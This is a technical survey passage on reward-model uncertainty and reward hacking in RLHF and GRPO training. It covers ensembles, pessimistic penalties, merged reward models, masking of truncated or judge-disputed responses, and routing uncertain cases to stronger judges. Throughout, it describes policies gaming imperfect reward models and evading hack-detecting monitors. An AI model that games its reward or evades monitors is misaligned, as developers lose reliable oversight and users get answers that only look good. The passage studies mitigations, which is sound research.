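Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models and that a KL penalty is still useful alongside them. They reached different conclusions about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization, partly because their methods could detect different hacks. In the gold-reward test bed, the gold model's score is the truth by definition. If the gold model also overrates lists, a policy that fills its answers with lists appears to be improving. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect such hacks because they inspected the text and used a judge with different training.

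The errors also came from different sources. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random, so the errors did not favour any particular kind of answer. Human preferences can contain consistent patterns, such as slightly favouring longer answers, that every reward model learns and policy training then exaggerates. Pessimism is better suited to random errors, because reward models are less likely to share them.

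A third difference is how far each policy had trained. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score at successive points in a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the original policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for a developer who trains on human preferences. The gold-reward experiments still show that pessimism can prevent hacking when the reward models make different mistakes.

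### One pessimistic reward model for all responses

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*. To save the computing resources an ensemble needs, Zhang and colleagues used their last-layer uncertainty estimate in a method called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). They also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic.

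Suppose two responses have the embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the reward model's weight on the second number could be too high or too low by one. Penalising each response separately lowers both rewards by one point. But any error in the weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so if the policy gives the two equally often, the errors cancel and its average reward is correct.

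AdvPO therefore looks for one set of last-layer weights that is plausible given the training data and makes the policy's responses look as bad as possible compared with a set of reference responses. The policy trains against the reward model with those weights. This amounts to subtracting from each reward a penalty proportional to

zᵀM⁻¹g

where z is the response's embedding, M summarises the embeddings in the preference data, and g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The penalty is large when a response lies in the same poorly covered direction as the policy's overall shift. An isolated unusual response may get a small penalty, or even a bonus if it lies in the opposite direction.

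Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters on human preferences and compared their responses using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: won–lost | Summaries: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, separate penalties | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
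| The same last-layer estimate, separate penalties | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries came from the reference responses, which were of high quality there. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also used reference responses best shows what the adversarial step adds, and AdvPO still won by 10.5 points on dialogue and 16 on summaries.

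### Predicting a range of rewards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a single reward model, PURM, to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The probability that one response beats another is the usual Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both ranges of possible rewards, so ordinary preference pairs are enough to train it. PURM measures a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses. For two responses the overlap is

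√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

and policy training uses the mean reward minus λ times the average overlap.

The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, served as a proxy for true quality. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's score on this second model began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, the score peaked higher and did not fall until about 3,000 steps, but hacking still occurred. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models delayed the fall only slightly. Both halves of the data came from the same sources, so the second reward model may share systematic errors with the first.

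The overlap measure counts an exceptionally high score as more certain because it overlaps less with other scores. This weakness could matter for reward hacking, which is most likely at such scores. If every reward has a standard deviation of 1, a response whose mean matches the others has an overlap of 1, while a response scoring four points higher has an overlap of 0.14. The comparison set contains up to 10,000 recent responses from the policy, so the overlap rises again once high scores become common.

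### A larger KL penalty for uncertain rewards

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, left the reward unchanged and multiplied each response's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. Moving the policy towards an uncertain response then costs more than moving it towards a well-understood one. The best policy under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to

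π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y)))

As the variance grows, the exponential approaches 1, so the reward has less and less influence on how often the policy gives that response.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem with independent Gaussian errors, using the variances in this way does not increase the chance that the trained policy is worse than the starting one. In a simulation with three possible responses, it reduced that chance from 39% to 0.15%. They also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward source, using models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. The quality of the final policies consistently varied less when training used the variances.

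That consistency can come with a much smaller average improvement. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained 40 GPT-2 policies with each method and scored them with a larger reward model. The starting policy averaged 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 between policies, while the variance-aware method raised it to only 0.22, with a variance of 0.012. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the ordinary PPO policies and 39% of the variance-aware ones would have ended below 0.19. The variance-aware method would therefore have avoided the worst results but made a decline more likely.

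The formula also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which is arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry reward model. With β = 1, a reward of 2 with variance 1 gives an exponent of 2, and a reward of 3 with variance 4 gives 0.75, so the formula favours the first response. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the exponents to −1 and 0, and the formula then favours the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the usual subtraction with a reciprocal discount, which has a similar problem. A discount that halves rewards lowers 2 to 1 but raises −2 to −1.

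### Merging the reward models

Another way to avoid the extra computation of running an ensemble is to average its members' parameters instead of their scores. WARM, a 2024 method, does this with reward models trained under different conditions. The resulting model runs at the usual speed, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety into one model. They copy part of each layer into eight "experts", one that processes every token and seven that each process only some tokens. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into an ordinary reward model, using merging weights tuned on 1,000 preference pairs. Training took about twice as long as for a single reward model, and scoring took the same time. An ensemble of four took four times as long as a single model for both.

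This October 2026 paper is also the most recent direct comparison of the ensemble rules. With reward models based on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the best merged model led to higher gold scores than the ensembles or WARM during most of policy training. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the final policies' responses:

| Ensemble rule | Merged model (six active experts): won–lost | Merged model (four active experts): won–lost |
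|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0%–17.6% | 11.8%–17.1% |
| Worst-case | 28.3%–11.5% | 27.0%–9.6% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 23.9%–13.7% | 16.5%–9.6% |

The plain mean did better than either pessimistic rule against both merged models. This result agrees more with Eisenstein and colleagues than with Coste and colleagues, even though Fu and Xue, like Coste and colleagues, used a gold model and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Averaging may therefore provide most of the benefit of an ensemble, and penalising disagreement may add little or make the policy worse.

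However, the reward models in this test were weak. The single TinyLlama reward model was right on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, and the best merged model was right on 57.6%. The gold scores of policies trained with the merged models also fell after their peak, though they stayed well above those of policies trained with the single reward model.

The larger tests are older: AdvPO's 7-billion-parameter policies date from 2024, and the Mistral-7B policies of Banerjee and colleagues date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues left models of around 70 billion parameters to future work. These results are therefore weak evidence about the far larger models that leading developers train in 2026. Those developers' reward models may make fewer random errors, and their policies may find more of the errors that the reward models share.

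### Does pessimism suppress good but unusual responses?

A penalty on disagreement lowers the reward of any uncertain response, even a good one. Suppose a routine answer has a mean reward of 1.0 and a variance of 0.1, while an original answer has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.44. If the penalty is λ times the variance, then with λ = 0.1 their rewards are 0.99 and 1.36, and training still favours the original answer. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.95 and 0.78, and training favours the routine answer, even though the original is better by the ensemble's best estimate.

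Strong pessimism can prevent useful learning. PURM worked well with λ = 10, but at λ = 100 the policy failed to explore and never learned a stable strategy. Consistent with this, Banerjee and Gopalan's cautious policies gained little on average, and the worst-case rule performed poorly in tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. But these experiments measured average quality, which doesn't show how many good responses the penalty suppressed or whether those responses were unusual.

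PURM's uncertainty does rise on material that is merely unfamiliar. It was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat. At λ = 10, the average penalty would rise from 0.31 points to between 0.46 and 0.65. This need not discourage good answers in those areas, because a penalty that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out when GRPO computes advantages, and PPO's value network can learn to predict it. The penalty discourages a good answer when that answer is less familiar than the other responses to the same prompt.

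Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that some pessimism is justified because scoring a response too low does less damage in the long run than scoring it too high. Training makes an overrated response more common, which compounds the error, whereas an underrated good response may have good alternatives. The argument is weaker when the alternatives are much worse. Training also makes an underrated response rarer, which leaves fewer chances to discover that it is good.

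Yan and colleagues still consider the worst-case rule too conservative on its own. Their reward model has several heads, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Policy training maximises a mixture of the reward from the most confident head and the worst case across all heads, so a good response that one head scores low loses only part of its reward. Their policies did better than ordinarily trained ones on several benchmarks. But in the PURM experiments, a policy trained with this method began to hack its reward after about 1,500 steps, no later than one trained with an ordinary reward model.

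Caution earlier in training can also increase reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own responses against an ensemble of three reward models. Keeping a model closer to its reference model in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, although it should have made that stage safer. The paper attributes this to responses outside the reward models' training distribution.

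## Should doubtful responses be masked in the policy update?

A penalty, such as one based on ensemble disagreement, can make a doubtful response's advantage negative, while a mask sets it to zero. The better choice depends on how often doubtful responses are bad, and on what happens to a kind of response that is always masked.

### When is a penalty better than a mask?

Suppose a good response should get an advantage of +1 and a bad one −1. A monitor flags some high-scoring responses as doubtful, and a fraction q of the flagged responses are good.

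| Treatment of a flagged response | Advantage it gets | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the high score | +1 | 4(1 − q) |
| Mask | 0 | 1 |
| Penalise | −1 | 4q |

Masking has the smallest error of the three when between a quarter and three quarters of the flagged responses are good. If fewer than a quarter are good, a penalty is better, because it teaches the policy that flagged responses are bad, which is usually true. If q is the fraction that are good, the ideal advantage is 2q − 1, which equals the earlier weight 1 − 2ρ when ρ = 1 − q is the chance that the high score is wrong.

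A reliable detector of reward hacking is therefore a reason to prefer a penalty to a mask. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking in code, subtracted a fixed 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward whenever it detected a hack. The true reward recovered and kept improving during training. On programming problems outside the training set, larger penalties cut the hacking rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. The paper did not compare these penalties with a mask. A penalty also gives the policy more information than a mask does about what the detector catches. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) found that monitors that leaked more learning signal suppressed hacking more but were evaded more often.

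### Can the policy drift into the masked region?

A masked response is not discouraged, so its share of the policy's output can grow. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses to a hard problem are right, 40% are wrong, and 40% are truncated because they hit the length limit before giving an answer. For simplicity, this example treats these as three options whose scores training can adjust separately. The last column shows the relative change in the truncated share after one small gradient step.

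| Treatment of truncated responses | Advantage if right | If wrong | If truncated | Change in truncated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0, no mask | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.2% |
| Mask, with the 0 kept in the group's mean and standard deviation | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.1% |
| Mask, with the 0 left out of them | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.6% |

In the last row, training raises the score of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones by the same amount. Wrong answers are more common, so lowering their score frees more probability than the right answers absorb, and the rest goes to truncated responses. In this simple model, the share of truncated responses stops growing once right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a real network it could grow further, because rewarding long correct answers may also make truncated ones more likely. If every response ended up masked, the rewards would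 contribute no gradient, and only something like a KL penalty could bring the policy back.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports experimental evidence for the same ordering, from training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 16 responses per problem. In the main training run, which used no mask, about 40% of responses were truncated at first. The truncated share fell without a mask, but rose steadily when the developers masked truncated responses and left them out of the group statistics. With this masking, accuracy among complete responses improved, but overall accuracy declined because more responses were truncated, and those count as incorrect. Masking truncated responses but keeping their zero rewards in the statistics gave intermediate results. The report describes the rise in truncation as a form of reward hacking.

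The three policies were equally accurate when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so masking did not improve accuracy at that limit. Training without a mask also shortened the average response in the main run from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens, at similar accuracy. The developers therefore used no mask in their final training.

### Truncated responses

Truncated responses are a useful test of masking because the cause of the doubt is known. They get a reward of zero, but some would have reached the right answer if allowed to continue. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system, treats this as noise in the reward, because the zero reward penalizes sound reasoning for its length alone. *DAPO* first masked the loss on truncated responses, then proposed a penalty that grows with response length within a set interval.

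Whether masking truncated responses helps seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with rising limits. Masking helped at 8,000 tokens, but the benefit shrank as the limit rose, and at 32,000 tokens penalising truncated responses worked better. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter answers and still did better when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, particularly on coding.

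*Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found a similar pattern with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and suggested why. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, where many truncated responses were extended reasoning that had run out of room. It helped little at 20,000 tokens, where truncated responses were more often repetitive text that never ended. In the calculation above, q is therefore high at the short limit and low at the long one, where the zero reward is usually correct.

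Drift did not occur in every case either. In *Part I*, masking reduced the proportion of truncated responses that repeated themselves without ending, and it shortened responses under the 8,000-token limit. The Skywork developers saw more truncation at about the same limit, but they started from a model already trained to write long chains of reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

A compromise is to mask only the truncated responses that might have been right. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with a mask that applies only if a response reaches the length limit without giving a wrong answer and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. They masked a random share of the qualifying responses and counted the rest as failures. Masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then fall quickly. With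 the conditional mask, performance was more stable and ended higher. Masking 30% of the qualifying responses made outputs grow about as fast as masking them all, so a partial mask did not remove the pressure towards longer outputs. More masking also made the policy's responses less varied.

### What a mask does to the rest of the group

GRPO compares each response with its group, so masking a doubtful response also changes the advantages of the others. In the earlier group, the rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first was in doubt. A program that masks the first response can still treat its reward in several ways when it computes the mean and standard deviation. The last column assumes that the policy was equally likely to produce each of the four responses.

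| Value counted for the masked response | Advantage of the second response | Advantage of the third and fourth | Probability of the masked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Rises |
| None | +1.41 | −0.71 | Unchanged |
| The mean of the other three | +1.63 | −0.82 | Unchanged |
| Zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | Falls |

If a masked response's doubtful reward is high and still counts in the group's statistics, the advantages of the other responses add up to less than zero. The update then takes probability away from them as a group, and the masked response gains some of it. A mask meant to stop the policy from learning a suspected hack can therefore slightly encourage it. Counting the reward as zero has the opposite effect and acts as a mild penalty. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this for responses whose written reasoning a probe rates as mostly for show, and it also sets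 their advantage to zero.

Replacing each masked reward with the mean of the others leaves the group's mean unchanged but shrinks its standard deviation. Suppose a program masks two of eight responses and the other six have rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If the statistics cover only those six, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the advantages are ±1. If the two masked responses count as 0.7 each, the sum of squared differences stays the same but is divided by eight instead of six, so the standard deviation falls to 0.087. The advantages grow by a factor of √(8/6), to about ±1.15.

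Masking m of G responses multiplies the remaining advantages by √(G/(G − m)), so masking six of eight doubles them. The squared advantages in the group add up to G unless the remaining rewards are all equal. A heavily masked group therefore has as much influence as any other, but its influence comes from very few responses.

*Part I* found that, even without a mask, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards produces excessively large gradients and unstable training when those rewards are nearly equal. Leaving out the division fixed this on easy problems, where nearly equal rewards were common, and made little difference on hard ones. A mask that removes the most extreme rewards would make groups with nearly equal rewards more common. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Part I* found more robust, would reduce the effect of a single heavily masked group.

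### Shrinking the advantage instead of removing it

UARM, the method proposed in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, gives each advantage a weight between zero and one. Its reward model predicts a series of quantiles instead of a single score. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the true reward should fall below nine times out of ten. The training loss for this quantile penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. UARM uses the middle quantile as the reward.

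The quantiles may be too close together or too far apart, so UARM checks them on held-out responses with known ratings. For each response, it counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover the true rating, starting with the narrowest. It then picks the number of gaps that covers 90% of these ratings. For a new response, the narrowest run of that many gaps forms a prediction interval, and a wide interval signals an unreliable reward. Setting intervals from held-out errors like this is called conformal prediction.

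UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance, (width/1.645)². It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and what remains is the signal variance. Then

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

advantage = weight × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

The conversion looks too conservative. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 makes the noise variance four times too large.

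The paper illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8. A long answer full of bold type and buzzwords gets a spurious 20, which raises the group mean to 9. Ordinary GRPO then gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. The table shows what UARM's formula does if the noise has a larger, invented standard deviation for the long answer and a standard deviation of 1 for the other three.

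| Treatment of the spurious response | Its advantage | Advantage of the good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.66 | −0.15 |
| UARM, noise standard deviation 10 | +0.40 | −0.22 |
| UARM, noise standard deviation 12 | +0.19 | −0.33 |
| UARM, noise standard deviation 14 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Mask, left out of the group statistics | 0 | About +1.2 |

UARM suppresses the spurious response, but it discourages the good one more than ordinary GRPO does. The formula still compares every reward with the unweighted group mean of 9, which the spurious score inflated. It also divides by a smaller standard deviation, which makes the good response's shortfall larger. With a noise standard deviation of 14, the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the rewards, so the signal variance drops to almost zero and the whole group stops contributing. Giving uncertain rewards less weight in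 the mean would put the good response above average, as the mask does.

The paper's experiments test reward prediction on fixed datasets, not the effect on a policy. Its abstract reports less reward hacking, but the paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work. Each method predicted the ratings of test responses, and the comparison kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty under that method. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained.

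| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best of the other methods | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on every dataset, though by a small margin. The methods differed in both prediction and selection, so a high R² could reflect better predictions, better selection, or both.

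The coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones. UARM's held-out responses come from the reward model's training data, and the policy's responses move away from that data during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, cites a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That checker was not a reward model and was not measured during policy training, but the gap shows how much an error rate can change when the responses change.

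Favoring responses with high estimated rewards undermines the intervals' coverage guarantee even before training changes the policy's responses. If a 90% interval lies entirely above the true reward for 5% of responses, a group of 16 independent responses has a 56% chance of including at least one that is overrated in this way. These overrated responses tend to get high advantages, so training makes them more common, while the coverage measured on held-out data stays the same. The paper acknowledges that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable and suggests recalibrating during training, which would require new trusted ratings of the policy's own responses.

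### Masking when two judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a mask in *Judging the Judges*. Their method, RaRE, is for questions without a single checkable answer. Two language models rate each response from 1 to 5 against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question.

RaRE takes the probabilities that each of two judges gives to the possible ratings and calculates that judge's average rating E and variance V. Each judge's confidence is 1/(1 + V), and the reward is the confidence-weighted average of the two E values, divided by 5. Suppose one judge gives all its probability to 4, while the other splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. The second judge has an average of 3, a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2, so the combined rating is 3.83 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5.

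RaRE masks a response's reward when the two ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, so a threshold of 0.30 means 1.2 points on a five-point scale. It replaces the masked reward with the mean of the unmasked rewards in the group, which makes the masked response's advantage zero. This substitution can enlarge the remaining advantages. It may not have done so here, because the paper lists reward scaling as switched off, although it also lists per-group standardisation.

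Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with eight responses per question. They tested it on the English questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where it scored 0.257 before training. Training with the best single judge, GPT-4o-mini, raised the score to 0.339. DeepSeek-V3.1 raised it to 0.338 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.296.

| Reward | Judges | Without the mask | With the mask |
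|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| Plain average | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Not reported | 0.295 |
| Confidence-weighted average | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini's rating alone | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, for the mask only | 0.339 | 0.342 |

The mask raised the score by 4.0 points for the first pair, where it removed about 5% of responses, and by 3.4 points for the confidence-weighted reward. It added only 0.3 points when GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. When the reward was a plain average of the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scores, the masked version did worse than either judge alone. Liu and colleagues consider the mask the most important part of RaRE, but for this pair the gain depended on combining it with the confidence weights.

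The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Scores for Gemini and DeepSeek come from 1,000 HealthBench questions, and the other pair's scores come from half of the benchmark.

| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average: share masked | Score | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.337 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.365 |
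| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | – |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold removes too much of the training signal and a loose one too little. That doesn't explain why masking 2% of responses was four points worse than masking none, while masking 5% was better. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. The paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench, about 0.01 either way on the full English set, reflect the choice of test questions but not this variation.

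Liu and colleagues repeated training five times for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the confidence-weighted reward scored 0.372 without the mask and 0.412 with it. The mask used a threshold of 0.40, which removed about 24% of responses. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.400, and the best single judge scored 0.406. They report that RaRE's advantage over single judges was not statistically significant.

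GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so policies trained on its ratings might have had an advantage. When a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded the same answers, the full method still scored highest, at 0.355 compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek with the mask fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone. The evidence is therefore stronger for combining confidence weights with the mask than for using the mask by itself.

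### What the disagreement mask removes

When two judges disagree, the same one may usually give the higher rating. Liu and colleagues inspected four further training runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The mask removed about a quarter of the 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the removed responses higher than DeepSeek had. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this response 4.99, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

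If the stricter judge is usually right, as it was there, most masked responses are bad, and penalising them would teach the policy more than masking them. Taking the lower of the two ratings would have discouraged the answer about the child. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mask could exclude cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. If instead one judge just rates everything lower, subtracting each judge's average before comparing the ratings would remove that part of the disagreement, much as centring does for reward models. They did not report results for either alternative.

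They also tested a variant that stored the masked responses, rescored them 10 to 50 steps later according to how the policy's probability of producing them had changed, and then trained on them. The variant never helped, and with Gemini and DeepSeek it scored between 0.248 and 0.284, compared with 0.295 when the responses stayed masked. The responses' new scores came from the policy itself, so they added no outside information about which judge was right.

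### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger judge can supply that information. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that needs little compute for most comparisons and sends only the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary constant in scores for single responses. A last layer similar to the Bayesian one described earlier estimates how far the pair lies from the training data.

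If this epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better response or marks a tie. The program then sets the reward difference to zero for a tie and to the same large number for any win, however narrow. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the others in its group.

Xu and colleagues do not route pairs that are uncertain only because people's preferences are split, since a better judge may help little with those. To test whether the uncertainty estimate picked useful cases, they compared routing by uncertainty with routing the same number of pairs at random. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs.

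| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench: by uncertainty | RewardBench: at random | RM-Bench: by uncertainty | RM-Bench: at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, but routing by uncertainty was still more efficient. On RewardBench, routing 9% of pairs to the judge by uncertainty took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy. Random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

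The gains were smaller in policy training. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. At two lower rates, sending random pairs did worse than using the reward model alone. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, sending uncertain pairs to the judge made almost no difference.

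None of these policies was trained with the uncertain pairs masked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge's verdicts and how much from no longer using unreliable scores. Routing avoids the drift that a mask allows, because every response still gets a reward. Routing can also be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid $18.42 for GPT-4o to judge all 6,400 responses in a training run, so sending it only the 5% on which two cheaper judges disagreed would cost about $0.92. Whether that helps depends on the stronger judge being right about those cases, and on the cheaper judges disagreeing when they are wrong.

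## Which reward errors does uncertainty weighting miss?

Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge helps only if the weaker judges' uncertainty is high when they are wrong. Automatic verifiers are useful for studying errors that come with no sign of uncertainty, because researchers who know the true answers can count every wrong verdict. A verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It may be a language model, or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs submitted code against tests.

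In a 2026 survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers (the false negative rate) and accepted 0% of wrong ones (the false positive rate). A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

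### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, and suppose that errors are random, so that their probability depends only on whether the response is right. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a fraction c of the policy's responses are right, the mean reward of a large group is a + Jc. Subtracting this mean gives right responses an average advantage of J(1 − c) and wrong ones −Jc. Without errors, these would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J. When both error rates equal ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, the factor that also shrinks the signal from noisy labels.

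For example, suppose 10% of responses to a problem are right and both error rates are 20%, so J = 0.6. Right responses get an average reward of 0.8, wrong ones get 0.2, and the group mean is 0.26. The average advantages are +0.54 for right responses and −0.06 for wrong ones, compared with +0.90 and −0.10 without reward errors.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) then gives the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses as J/σ. Dividing by σ cannot change the direction of learning, but errors change σ as well as J. The table shows the gap for three verifiers with the same J.

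| Verifier | J | Gap on a hard problem (10% right) | Gap on an easy problem (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 40% false positives | 0.6 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| 40% false negatives | 0.6 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| 20% of each | 0.6 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Most responses to a hard problem are wrong, so false positives add a lot of variance to the rewards, and dividing by the larger standard deviation weakens the signal further. False negatives reduce the variance on hard problems, which offsets part of the lost signal. Gupta and Joshi report a result from Rad and colleagues' coding experiments that fits this explanation. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did.

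Rad and colleagues argue that random reward errors slow learning but don't change its outcome as long as J is above zero. In their model, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with correct rewards, though at J = 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal at J = 0. They assume that the policy sometimes gives a right answer and that training can continue as long as necessary. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, slower learning can lower the final score.

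### Do models tolerate random errors in practice?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

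Masking could have helped only a little in this experiment. Even a mask that caught every reversed question would probably recover at most about four points, and it would remove 40% of the training questions. A real estimator also couldn't detect the errors if they were truly random, because no feature of a response would indicate whether its reward was wrong.

Tolerance of reversed rewards depends on the model and the training set-up. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute Qwen's greater tolerance to its stronger reasoning after pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those experiments used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes over the data, and no limit on how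 far one update could move the policy.

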